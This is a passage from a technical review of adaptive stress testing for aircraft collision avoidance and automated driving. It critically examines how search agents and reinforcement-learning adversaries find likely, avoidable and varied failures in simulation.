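Both remedies from epidemiology would work here, but both require changing the simulator. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) give each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers. Buffalo and colleagues compute each number from the seed and a label for the event, which for aircraft might be "aircraft 2, turn rate, second 31". The pilots' commands could still differ between the runs, but only where the disturbance model makes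 them depend on the state.

A tester who can't change the simulator can check the results afterwards by continuing each run many times from the moment the two diverge, using fresh random seeds, and comparing how often an NMAC follows. If TCAS avoids an NMAC in nearly all continuations and ACAS X in few, the difference comes from the systems. Neither paper reports such a check, but the 2018 paper plots the turn rates and vertical speeds in both runs for three encounters, so readers can compare those by eye.

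### Ten starts against twenty-two

Lee and colleagues used DAST to search for failures that occurred with ACAS Xa version 0.10.3 but not with TCAS II version 7.1, and for the reverse. In each direction, they searched from 2,700 two-aircraft starting points, ran 3,000 iterations per search, and kept the ten best paths from each starting point.

| System that failed | Baseline that did not | Paths with an NMAC, of 27,000 | Starts with such a path, of 2,700 |
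|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

They emphasize the paths, of which TCAS has 39% more, and are reassured that this agrees in direction with direct Monte Carlo studies. The number of starts from which the search found a failure is a fairer measure. The ten best paths from one start come from the same search tree and may share most of their seeds, so several may be small variations of one encounter. ACAS X averages 2.8 failing paths per successful start and TCAS 1.8, which narrows the gap between the path counts but doesn't make ACAS X less safe.

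The starts also give stronger evidence of a difference than the paths do. If both directions were equally productive, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 among the 32 successful starts would occur by chance about one time in twenty. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 39 among the 67 paths would occur about one time in five, even if all the paths were independent.

Neither comparison is a ratio of risks, for the same reason that a find rate isn't a probability of failure. Both counts also leave out encounters in which both systems fail. In the MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluation, TCAS had about 44 more NMACs per million encounters than ACAS Xa. This implies only that encounters in which TCAS alone fails outnumber those in which ACAS Xa alone fails by about 44 per million. The two numbers could be 54 and 10, a ratio of more than five, or 144 and 100, a ratio of 1.4.

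The searches may not have been equally strict either. When testing ACAS X, Lee and colleagues strongly penalized paths on which a pilot accelerates heavily against an advisory, because the developers already knew about that kind of failure. The journal article, which added the searches for TCAS failures, doesn't mention this penalty. If those searches ran without it, they could report a kind of failure in TCAS that was penalized in the ACAS X searches.

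### Waiting longer before an alert

In one of the ACAS X failures, aircraft 1 flies roughly straight and level while aircraft 2 turns and climbs at more than 80 feet per second. ACAS X advises the pilot of aircraft 2 to stop climbing, but the pilot can't level off in time, and the NMAC occurs 45 seconds after the start. TCAS gives both pilots advisories earlier, and the aircraft stay apart.

The timing of the alert is critical because aircraft 2 is climbing at 80 feet per second. It climbs 400 feet in the five seconds before the pilot reacts, and nearly 400 more in the ten seconds it takes to level off at a quarter of g. An aircraft climbing at the normal advisory rate of 25 feet per second would need only about 165 feet in total. Alerting a few seconds later therefore reduces separation only slightly in an ordinary encounter, but can eliminate it when an aircraft is climbing this fast.

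ACAS X avoids many alerts by waiting. In one set of 293,101 simulated encounters, it produced 121,267 alerts, while TCAS produced 252,656. Lee and colleagues judge all the ACAS X failures they found to be rare in real operations, so this encounter alone is a weak reason to make the system alert earlier.

In one of the TCAS failures, two aircraft approach almost head-on at the same altitude. Aircraft 2 changes its vertical speed after 17 seconds, and TCAS issues its first advisories just as the aircraft cross in altitude. The pilots follow them, which brings the aircraft closer together. TCAS reverses the advisories, but the aircraft cross again before the pilots respond, and the new manoeuvres lead to a third crossing and an NMAC at 40 seconds. ACAS X issues advisories slightly earlier and does not change them.

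Lee and colleagues suspect that better tracking helped ACAS X. Its filter estimates the other aircraft's vertical speed with less error and delay than the filter in TCAS. A system that detects a manoeuvre sooner can choose the right direction at once, without alerting in more encounters.

ACAS X also acts earlier than TCAS in two of the other three TCAS failures described, so it doesn't always alert later. But DAST looks for encounters that one system handles badly and the other well, so these examples can't show which system usually alerts first.

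### Comparing versions of the same software

*Regression testing* compares a new version of a program with an older one to check whether the update broke anything. *N-Version Assessment and Enhancement of Generative AI* (2024) calls it the most common form of differential testing, which compares the behaviour of several versions of a program. Lee and colleagues recommend DAST for regression testing, but both of their experiments compare separately designed systems.

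DAST should be better suited in one respect to comparing successive versions of a system. If an update changes a single rule, the two runs, including their disturbances, stay identical until that rule applies. A retrained neural network is a harder case because its outputs may differ slightly from the first step, so the two runs diverge immediately.

In *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023), Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell built on DAST and removed most of this problem. Their two simulators share the disturbances instead of a seed, so a simulated crowd receives the same commands whichever robot is moving through it. Their reward favours large differences between the robots' actions and final states, and ignores likelihood. They compared three snapshots of one robot's neural network from different stages of its training and showed videos of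 the results to 40 people. The viewers picked the better snapshot in 114 of 120 comparisons, but in only 65 of 120 when the videos came from uniformly sampled disturbances. This is good evidence that a paired search finds informative differences, though it doesn't measure how well the search finds failures.

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes CoCoMagic, a program that searches two versions of an automated driving system together. Like Lee and colleagues, they search both versions because a search for severe errors in one isn't aimed at errors that the update caused. CoCoMagic changes a traffic scene in a way that should have a predictable effect. Adding fog, for instance, should make the car slow down. The program then looks for scenes in which one version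 breaks that expectation much more than the other. It has no disturbance model, but penalizes scenes that are far from those in earlier recorded runs. The penalty keeps the results realistic but doesn't show how likely each one is.

Repeating a search for every update takes a lot of computation. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, reduce it by reusing what search agents learned from earlier versions. They train a new network from scratch, along with a second network that sets how much weight each older agent gets in each state. They tested this on ten versions of a simulated car whose blind spot shrank from 30 degrees to 6. For some versions, the combined agent needed less than a tenth of the training steps that an agent without earlier experience needed. Retraining only the last layer of the previous agent usually gave worse final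 results than starting again. The method searches for any failure of the new version, so a tester still has to run those failures on the old version to find out which ones the update introduced.

A failure that developers have repaired can also serve as a regression test, but replaying a single path is unreliable. If the next version brakes a tenth of a second earlier, the exact collision may disappear while its cause remains. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a way to turn one driving failure into a family of controlled variations, and to check from the record of each run that the cause is the same. Engineers can rerun the variations after an update to see whether the fault is gone or just occurs under slightly different conditions.

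## Automated driving: neural-network adversaries at a pedestrian crossing

The first application of AST to driving, by Koren and colleagues in 2018, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing on an otherwise empty two-lane road. They wanted to compare tree search with a new kind of search agent, a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning (DRL), and kept the scenario simple so that the difference would be easy to see.

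### A car that ignores people beside the road

The system under test is a modified Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The original IDM calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, its distance to the vehicle ahead, and the difference in their speeds. It doesn't cover pedestrians, so Koren and colleagues made it treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. Someone walking across has almost no speed along the road, so the car stops as it would for a stationary vehicle. If the road is clear, the car drives at 25 miles per hour (11.17 metres per second).

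The modified model ignores anyone who hasn't yet stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the car unsafe, but they were testing the search, so a known weakness was useful.

The experiments used three scenarios. In scenario 1, a pedestrian starts two metres from the centre of the car's lane, roughly at the kerb, and walks toward the road at 1.4 metres per second. In scenario 2, the pedestrian starts two metres farther back. Walking those two metres takes 1.4 seconds, and a car at its desired speed travels 16 metres in that time without reacting. In scenario 3, two pedestrians cross from opposite sides.

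At each time step, the agent sets six disturbances per pedestrian, two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's readings of position and velocity. The sensor errors have little effect. A position error of 10 centimetres, which is typical in this disturbance model, can delay the car's reaction to a walking pedestrian by about 0.07 seconds, during which the car travels 0.8 metres.

The disturbance model also assumes that pedestrians on average hold their course, whatever the car does. For a similar test at a zebra crossing, *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) uses a model of how people perceive traffic and decide when to cross. The model's developers checked it against experiments with human participants.

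### How the network learns to cause a collision

The neural network controls the disturbances more directly than tree search, which controls them through seeds. The network takes the position and velocity of each pedestrian relative to the car and outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution over the disturbances, with six components per pedestrian. The program draws the disturbances from this distribution, so the agent keeps trying variations on what it has learned. Training also adjusts the spread of the distribution, which does not depend on the network's input.

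Training uses a *policy gradient*, an estimate of how the expected reward would change with each of the network's weights. The program simulates a batch of runs with the current network. It then estimates each disturbance's *advantage*, which is how much the reward that followed it exceeded the average reward from that situation under the current network. It then changes the weights so that disturbances with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable.

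For example, suppose the network's mean for a pedestrian's acceleration toward the car is 0. In one run the program draws +0.1, the pedestrian ends up closer to the car, and the advantage is 500. In another it draws −0.1, and the advantage is −500. The change in the mean is proportional to the advantage times the draw's deviation from the mean. That product is +50 in both cases, so both the successful and the unsuccessful run raise the mean acceleration toward the car.

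Each batch gives information only about disturbances near the current means, so a large change could ruin a network that had begun to work. *Trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), the algorithm that Koren and colleagues use, limits how much the distribution can change in one update, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is (Δμ)² / (2σ²), where Δμ is the shift in the mean. If the published step size of 0.1 is the limit on the divergence, as is usual for TRPO, a mean can move by at most about 0.45σ per update.

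The network can therefore strengthen a promising disturbance gradually, which tree search can't do with seeds. In scenario 1, both methods send the pedestrian into the road and then toward the car. With tree search, the pedestrian nearly stops and then turns sharply into the car's path. The network finds a smoother route that needs less acceleration.

The neural network can also control each pedestrian separately. In scenario 3, the car hits only the second pedestrian, so any unusual movement by the first adds a penalty unless it helps cause the collision. Tree search uses a single seed to set both pedestrians' movements, and as a result the first pedestrian accelerates hard toward the far side of the road. With the network, the first pedestrian turns slightly and then holds a steady course.

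However, the network requires more access to the simulator than tree search, which needs only the list of seeds. The network has to set each disturbance directly, and in this version it also takes everyone's position as input. That input still omits the time remaining and the memory of the filter that smooths the car's sensor readings, both of which are part of the simulator's full state.

### Did the network need less than 1% of the simulation?

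Koren and colleagues report that, in all three scenarios, DRL found collisions that were more likely than those tree search found, and needed less than 1% as many simulator steps. Their figures support the claim about simulator steps in only two of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Tree search: reward | DRL: reward | Tree search: steps as published | Tree search: average steps per search | DRL: steps |
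|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −131 | −62 | 491 million | 4.91 million | 800,000 |
| 2 | −38 | −1.7 | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 800,000 |
| 3 | −161 | −52 | 1.61 billion | 16.1 million | 1 million |

Based on the published counts, deep reinforcement learning used 0.16% as many steps as tree search in scenario 1 and 0.06% as many in scenario 3, but 43% as many in scenario 2.

The published tree-search step counts are also 100 times the average for a single search. Koren and colleagues ran 100 searches, averaged the number of steps, and multiplied the average by 100 to represent the computation needed for confidence in the result. They don't mention a similar factor for the network, although its training also depends on random draws and can produce poor results. Without the factor of 100, DRL used 16% as many steps as tree search in scenario 1, 43 times as many in scenario 2, and 6% as many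 in scenario 3.

The two counts also have different endpoints. The tree-search count stops at the first collision in any simulated run, while the DRL count continues until training has converged on a likely collision. This favours tree search, because the first collision found may be far from the most likely one.

A fairer comparison would count all the steps in a complete tree search. With the published settings of 2,000 iterations and up to 100 steps per run, a single search from the start takes at most 200,000 steps. The average in scenario 1 is far higher, at 4.91 million, so Koren and colleagues must have used the older version of the algorithm, which searches again before every step of the run and can take up to 20 million steps. DRL needed 4% to 5% of that maximum in every scenario. The network probably needed fewer steps for the whole task, but by a factor of at most 20 to 25, not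 the more than 100 that Koren and colleagues claim.

The rewards favour DRL more consistently, although part of the gap comes from harmless sensor noise. Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree-search rewards without the penalty for sensor errors and got −71, −15 and −104. This reduces DRL's lead in scenario 1 from 69 to 9. They didn't rerun the simulation without the errors, so they can't be sure that the same collisions would still happen.

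In scenario 2 the tree-search path may be quite ordinary. At the typical penalty of 1.2 per step, about 30 steps of normal noise would give a total of −38. The network's path scores −1.7 because nearly all its disturbances are close to zero, which gives it a higher density, but real sensors are never this accurate for a whole run. The tree-search path may therefore be the better example of how this accident would usually look.

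Koren and colleagues didn't include direct Monte Carlo in the comparison. They write that in scenario 2 the pedestrian's average behaviour should already lead to a collision, so a single run with all disturbances set to zero might have revealed the weakness. Tree search needed an average of 18,500 steps there, equivalent to 185 full-length runs. Direct Monte Carlo would probably have found a collision in a similar number of runs, because tree search has learned little by then.

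This baseline matters because reinforcement learning doesn't always beat random testing. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier comparison that had favoured reinforcement learning. When they removed a confounding factor in how collisions were measured, it no longer outperformed random test generation. They suggest two possible reasons, contradictory or useless terms in the reward and the division of continuous quantities into a few categories.

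### One network for many starting situations

The 2018 network had to be retrained for every starting situation and needed access to the simulator's state. Koren and Kochenderfer removed both requirements in their 2019 paper. They used a *recurrent* neural network, which carries a set of internal numbers from each time step to the next. Its input is the disturbance it produced at the previous step. The internal numbers replace the simulator's state, as the list of seeds does in tree search, but the network learns which information about the past to keep.

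To cover many starting situations, Koren and Kochenderfer drew a new one at random for each training run and added it to the input at every step. It consists of five numbers: the pedestrian's position in two directions, the pedestrian's speed, and the car's position and speed. For example, the car could start between 26 and 44 metres before the crossing, at 19 to 31 miles per hour.

For comparison, they halved each of the five ranges, giving 32 regions, and ran the older methods separately from the centre of each region. Dividing each range into three would have required 243 searches. The 2019 reward is different, so the totals can't be compared with those from 2018.

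| Search agent | Collisions found, of 32 | Average reward of those collisions | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | −192.9 | −145.8 |
| Network that sees positions and velocities, one per start | 29 | −229.8 | −139.4 |
| Recurrent network, one per start | 30 | −236.3 | −125.5 |
| General recurrent network, from the 32 centres | 25 | −148.5 | −98.9 |
| General recurrent network, best of several starts in each region | 32 | −133.9 | −91.7 |

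The third row shows that the recurrent network lost nothing important by working without the simulator's state. The general network found more likely collisions than any other method, even from centre points it had not specifically trained on. It was also quicker, as its best collision stopped improving after about 100 training iterations, while the separate networks were still improving after 500 in total, or about 15 each.

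The perfect score in the last row comes from an easier test, because Koren and Kochenderfer sampled several starts in each region and kept the best result, whereas the older methods had only one start per region. From the same 32 centres, the general network found collisions in 25 cases, fewer than either kind of separately trained network. A tester interested in one starting situation, such as one from an accident report, may therefore do better to train a network for it.

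The averages are also hard to compare, because each includes only the collisions that its method found. Runs without a collision were left out because their penalty would have dominated an average over all 32 starts. A method that finds no collision from the most difficult starts therefore gets a better average, because the collisions from those starts would have been the least likely. This probably explains why tree search has a better average than the separate networks but a worse best result. It may also inflate the general network's average over 25 centres, but it does not affect that network's best reward.

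The paper leaves unclear whether the 100 training iterations took about 5 million or about 50 million simulator steps. It gives a batch size of 500,000 steps but describes this as 1,000 runs of up to 50 steps, which is at most 50,000.

Testers can also search for dangerous starts directly. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) first train an adversary car from a narrow range of starts and record its actions in each collision. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, then looks for other starting positions and speeds from which the same actions cause a collision. In tests of two simulated neural-network drivers, this method found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone with the same budget. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the program that generates the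 starting scene and does not change how the traffic behaves.

### From the crossing to a commercial truck

Driving models like the one in the 2018 test are easy to defeat, so finding failures in them reveals little about commercial software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues worked with the developer Torc Robotics to apply AST to an automated truck's planning software. In their scenario, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane on a highway. The agent controls only the error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position, and the reward at each step is still the log-probability of the disturbance.

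With randomly drawn errors, the standard IDM crashed in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000. After 1,000 training runs, the AST agent caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 new runs. Warner and colleagues then moved the other vehicle's merge point five metres in either direction without retraining the agent, and all 100 runs with each change ended in a collision.

This is good evidence that a trained adversary can find failures in software far more robust than the IDM, using less simulation than random tests that had found none. The evidence that it finds the *most likely* failures is much weaker. Warner and colleagues compared AST with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs found so far, then uses it to produce new ones. DiFS caused collisions in only 3.1% of its 300 runs, but their average log-probability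 was about −1,491, compared with −2,870 for AST. The DiFS failures were about as likely as ordinary random runs.

Warner and colleagues also report that DiFS consistently found the most likely failures. This comparison matters because AST needs to find only one very likely collision, which an average over all of an agent's collisions can hide. They trace part of the problem to the AST agent adding an unnecessary error to the right before the error to the left that causes a collision. The agent's failures also tended to follow a single pattern.

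In practice, a large penalty can lead the search to less likely runs. Raising the fixed penalty for a run without a collision from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the share of runs that ended in a collision from 72% to 96%, but lowered the average log-probability from −2,124 to −5,360. The learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the network, had an even larger effect. The agent caused collisions in 96% of runs at a rate of 0.0003 but in only 3% at 0.001, so a tester who tried only the second value could easily have concluded that the truck was hard to force into a collision.

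### Adversaries without a disturbance model

Many other recent driving tests train adversaries in a similar way but don't use likelihood. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a car to obstruct the vehicle under test, with a setting for how aggressive it was. Their reward combined terms for blocking and slowing the other vehicle with terms for driving efficiently and staying on the road. They tested a rule-based driver and two neural networks at five levels of aggression.

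| Driver under test | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, derived from the IDM | 2% | 0% | 28% | 96% | 98% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% | 96% |
| Neural network with memory | 30% | 24% | 32% | 98% | 98% |

The percentages are the shares of runs that ended in a collision. Guo and colleagues use the levels to find out how much pressure a driver can withstand, but the adversary's reward also changes. The adversary loses a point for a collision at the two lowest levels and gains one from level 3 up. The sharp rise in collisions is therefore partly due to rewarding the adversary for them. At the two highest levels, almost every run ends in a collision whichever driver is under test, so those levels can't distinguish a good driver from a bad one. The results also don't indicate how often a real driver would behave like a level 4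 adversary.

In *MARL-OT*, Liang and Zheng (2025) train three cars together to surround the vehicle under test, then switch them to fixed patterns based on real crashes, such as cutting in and braking. In tests of an IDM driver on four-lane roads, they found safety violations in 9.3% to 14.9% of runs, depending on the type of road. The rate was 4.7% to 11.0% with cars trained to act independently, and 0.1% to 5.4% with cars making random manoeuvres. The advantage of learning was largest where traffic conflicts are rare, as on a straight road, and smallest where lanes merge. Liang and Zheng also asked five experienced testers to rate the realism of sample scenes, and the median rating was above 4 out of 5 for every type of road. These ratings can't replace a disturbance model, because a scene can look realistic and still be extremely rare.

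Some developers use adversaries mainly to improve the driving software. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) start with a traffic model learned from recorded driving and train it to make a few vehicles hostile. They then train the planner against this traffic, while limiting how far the planner's driving can depart from normal. Realism is one criterion for choosing the hostile vehicles, but the adversary's objective is to make the planner perform badly, however improbable the situation.

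Likelihood is still essential for measuring risk, because without probabilities a tester can't convert the collisions in deliberately dangerous traffic into a collision rate for normal driving. *TeraSim* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust how often dangerous behaviour occurs in simulated traffic, and calibrates that behaviour with data on real accidents. It reports estimating collision rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation.

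## Getting failures that are the vehicle's fault and differ from one another

A search can reliably produce collisions and still be of little use to a car's designers. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019), co-written by Kochenderfer, one of AST's inventors, describes two problems with AST. AST often finds collisions that the car couldn't have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into a car that has already stopped. It also tends to return the same kind of failure over and over.

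Both problems follow from the objective that Lee and colleagues gave AST, which is to find the single most likely path to a failure. The reward doesn't depend on whether better driving would have prevented the collision. Improving the vehicle makes this worse, because once developers have fixed the avoidable failures that were likely to occur, the most likely remaining failure is probably unavoidable.

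The search repeats similar failures because it looks for the single most likely one. Suppose the most likely collision has a likelihood of 1 in 10,000, thirty slight variations of it have 1 in 20,000 each, and a completely different collision has 1 in 50,000. A list of the 25 most likely failure paths then contains only the first kind of collision, and a new search from the same start moves toward that kind again.

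### Safe distance and proper response

Corso and colleagues used *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules, to decide which collisions are the car's fault. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at the company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No car can rule out every accident, so RSS requires only that a car never cause one and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

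The central idea is a minimum safe distance. For a car following another in the same lane, it is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_min until it stops. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car needs.

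Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres while braking. The safe distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the safe distance would be 68.2 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these parameters, because more cautious values account for more of what can happen but restrict normal traffic more.

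RSS defines a similar safe distance to the side. A situation is dangerous only if two road users are too close in both directions, and the *proper response* depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that has come too close to the one in front must brake at b_min or harder once its response time is over. Two cars that drift together while driving side by side must stop moving sideways. Anyone who doesn't respond properly is responsible for the accident that follows. If everyone responds properly, no collisions occur within the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of this for cars driving in line.

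### Counting only collisions that are the car's fault

Corso and colleagues classify the car's behaviour at every time step as proper or improper. A collision counts as a failure only if the share of improper steps is above a threshold that the tester sets. With a threshold of 10%, a 50-step run would need at least six improper steps. The reward function treats any other collision as if the run hadn't failed.

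Corso and colleagues tested this on the pedestrian crossing scenario, with a response time of zero and a required braking rate of 0.7 g. A car driving at 25 miles per hour toward a pedestrian in its lane then has a safe distance of 9.1 metres, and RSS doesn't require it to brake before that. At 0.4 g, it would have to start braking at 15.9 metres. The same run can therefore be proper under one setting and improper under the other, and they warn that the parameters affect which failures AST finds.

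They trained a neural network with each reward, sampled 1,000 disturbance sequences from each network, and kept the ones that ended in a collision. Under the plain reward, the car was not at fault in most of these collisions. In one example, it slows down and keeps going straight while the pedestrian walks into its side. Under the RSS reward, every collision involved some improper behaviour, and in most of them the car behaved improperly for more than 25% of the run. In one of these, the pedestrian steps out in front of the car and the car doesn't stop.

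This is good evidence that the changed reward redirects the search, at least in this scenario. Corso and colleagues don't compare the likelihoods of the two sets of collisions, so we don't know how much less likely the new collisions are. The car in the second example fails to stop because of sensor noise, so its planning software may have reacted sensibly to false readings. Blame here applies to the car as a whole, and engineers still have to find out which part needs repair.

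The printed reward also has a sign error. A run without a blameworthy collision receives −α − βf, which falls as the car's behaviour gets worse. The last term should be +βf, since it is meant to lead the search toward improper behaviour. Even with that correction, f is zero in every run in which the car behaves properly, so the final reward no longer favours bringing the pedestrian closer before the car has made its first mistake.

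With the narrower failure event, AST still looks for the most likely path, but only among collisions that are the car's fault. The likelihood of the path it finds is then an upper bound for those collisions only.

A car can also be blameless for a collision it could have avoided. Corso and colleagues used only the RSS rules on longitudinal and lateral distance. They left out the rules that a driver must take care where visibility is limited and must prevent an accident whenever that is possible without causing another. Under the rules they used, a car that keeps straight while a pedestrian walks into its side is blameless, even if it had time to stop. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) follows the driving benchmark nuPlan in using a much stricter rule, under which any contact with a vulnerable road user is the car's fault. Under that rule, all the pedestrian collisions that the RSS reward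 screens out would count as the car's fault.

*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) bases the reward on human judgement instead of a formula. People labelled moments in simulated motorway traffic as dangerous or safe, a neural network learned from the labels, and the reward favoured runs with many dangerous moments. In one of two starting situations, the median share of steps that were improper under RSS was 32%, compared with 21% for a reward based on the distance to the car ahead. The reward has no likelihood term, so the dangerous failures it finds may or may not be likely. The search chose one of five manoeuvres for each of eight vehicles at every step, which gives 390,625 combinations, and Du and Driggs-Campbell doubted that anyone could assign realistic probabilities to them.

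### Would a careful driver have avoided it?

A more direct way to test whether a collision was avoidable is to replay the encounter with a different driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the adversary's movements fixed and replaces the car's response with a reference driver's. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the car under test is responsible for it. The idea comes from UN Regulation 157, which compares automated lane-keeping systems with a careful and competent human driver.

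Xiao and colleagues used three reference drivers: the regulation's model, which brakes harder as the danger grows, a Japanese model, and one based on RSS. They compared CARS, their own generator of dangerous traffic, with two earlier generators (STRIVE and SafeSim) and a simple rule-based interceptor. The table shows the share of each generator's collisions that the reference driver would have avoided.

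| Generator | UN regulation model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Rule-based interceptor | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |

Most collisions from the other generators are thus poor evidence against the car, whichever reference driver the tester prefers. For CARS, all three reference drivers avoid 73.8% of the collisions, and none avoids another 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, whether the collision counts as avoidable depends on the reference driver. These drivers can only brake, which is a serious limit where steering matters. At roundabouts, the share of collisions avoided by the regulation's model fell to 57.5%. The study covers only vehicles, so it offers no reference for the pedestrian crossing.

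CARS doesn't account for how likely the adversary's behaviour is, but AST could use the same test. Differential AST with a careful reference driver as the baseline would search for the most likely collision that this driver avoids.

Simpler checks are based on how much room the car had. In Humeniuk and colleagues' Dynasto, the adversary earns a large bonus for a collision only if it left the car a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. When both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, Dynasto's formula requires a gap of 10 metres, which the rear car covers in 0.4 seconds. The RSS formula with the parameters used above requires about 62 metres. Many cut-ins that count as fair in Dynasto would therefore break the RSS rule.

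In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) use language models to write traffic scenarios. They call a collision avoidable if, at any moment in the two seconds before impact, the car had five metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. They chose these thresholds themselves. The share of collisions that were avoidable was 39.8% when the car's target speed was 60 miles per hour and 80.3% when the target was 20% lower.

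That result shows a weakness in judging avoidability by the last seconds before impact. Under the stopping rule, the car needs about 57 metres of clear road at 60 miles per hour and 37 metres at 48. A faster car therefore has more collisions that count as unavoidable, even though it chose its own speed. Speed isn't the whole explanation, since the share stayed at 31% for another generator in the same comparison. But a tester who discards unavoidable collisions should first check whether the car's earlier decisions made them unavoidable.

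Li and colleagues describe the two errors a tester has to balance. A *false rejection* occurs when a car fails a test it could not have passed, and a *false acceptance* occurs when the criteria are so loose that a bad car passes. Filtering by blame reduces false rejections, but a lenient rule also removes real faults from the results.

### A reward for unlike failures

For the problem of repetition, Corso and colleagues measure how much the routes in two failures differ. They divide each route into n segments, take the average position in each segment, and calculate

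D = (1/n) × the sum of the distances between corresponding average positions.

If n is 3 and the distances are 1, 2 and 6 metres, the dissimilarity is 3 metres. Under the changed reward, a run that ends in failure receives γ times its average dissimilarity to the best failures found so far, instead of zero. The tester chooses γ.

In the test, two cars drive toward a crossing, one behind the other, while a pedestrian steps out from each side. A failure occurs if the first car comes within half a metre of a pedestrian or the second car. Tree search ran for the same number of iterations with each reward and returned 25 failures.

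| Type of failure | Plain reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian moves too close to the first car | 25 | 15 |
| The first car brakes too little and gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

All 25 failures found with the plain reward follow one pattern, in which the first car stops well before the crossing and a pedestrian then approaches it. The search with the changed reward found ten failures that may point to faults in the driving software, although that reward contains no rule about blame. The evidence comes from only one scenario, and failures from a single search tree are not independent. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards to future work.

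With the dissimilarity bonus, the best-scoring path is no longer the most likely failure. When γ = 100, an average dissimilarity of 3 metres adds 300 points, enough to offset 300 standard deviations of extra disturbance over the run. Probability theory does not determine how to weigh dissimilarity against disturbance. The bonus for a run also shrinks during the search as similar failures are added to the list. In tree search, a branch may therefore keep a high average because of earlier bonuses that its runs would no longer receive.

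A tester could avoid this by searching in rounds. Each round would count only failures that differ by at least a set amount from all those found in earlier rounds, and would rank them by likelihood alone. The result would again have a clear meaning, as the likeliest failure that meets this requirement.

The choice of dissimilarity measure matters in either case. Two pedestrians who walk the same line at different constant speeds have a dissimilarity close to zero, although the car may have had twice as long to react to one of them. Two pedestrians who approach from opposite kerbs have a large dissimilarity, even if the car makes the same mistake both times.

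### Grouping failures and describing them

Clustering sorts failures after the search and leaves the reward unchanged. Humeniuk and colleagues turn each failure into a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, then brakes, then the cars collide". They measure the difference between two failures by how many events they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. An algorithm then groups failures that resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. It reduced about 200 failures per driving system to about 12 patterns, few enough for an engineer to look through in an afternoon. The patterns included changing lanes into an adjacent car and not braking for a slowing one. But clustering can't add variety that the search didn't find, and the 25 failures from the plain reward would probably form a single group.

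The number of failure clusters is hard to interpret without knowing how a cluster is defined. Ghazal and colleagues report about 405 clusters per run at the higher speed, from about 409 collisions. Nearly every collision is its own cluster under their definition, which separates two collisions if either of the other two vehicles had a different planned position or 10-mph speed band at any of six moments.

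Variety can also come from real accidents. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) selected 235 crashes from US records of automated vehicles, sorted them into 20 clusters, and had a language model write one test scenario per cluster. This gives rare kinds of crash the same weight as common ones, in a sample where 91% of crashes happened at intersections. The method covers only kinds of crash that have already happened, so it complements a search for new ones.

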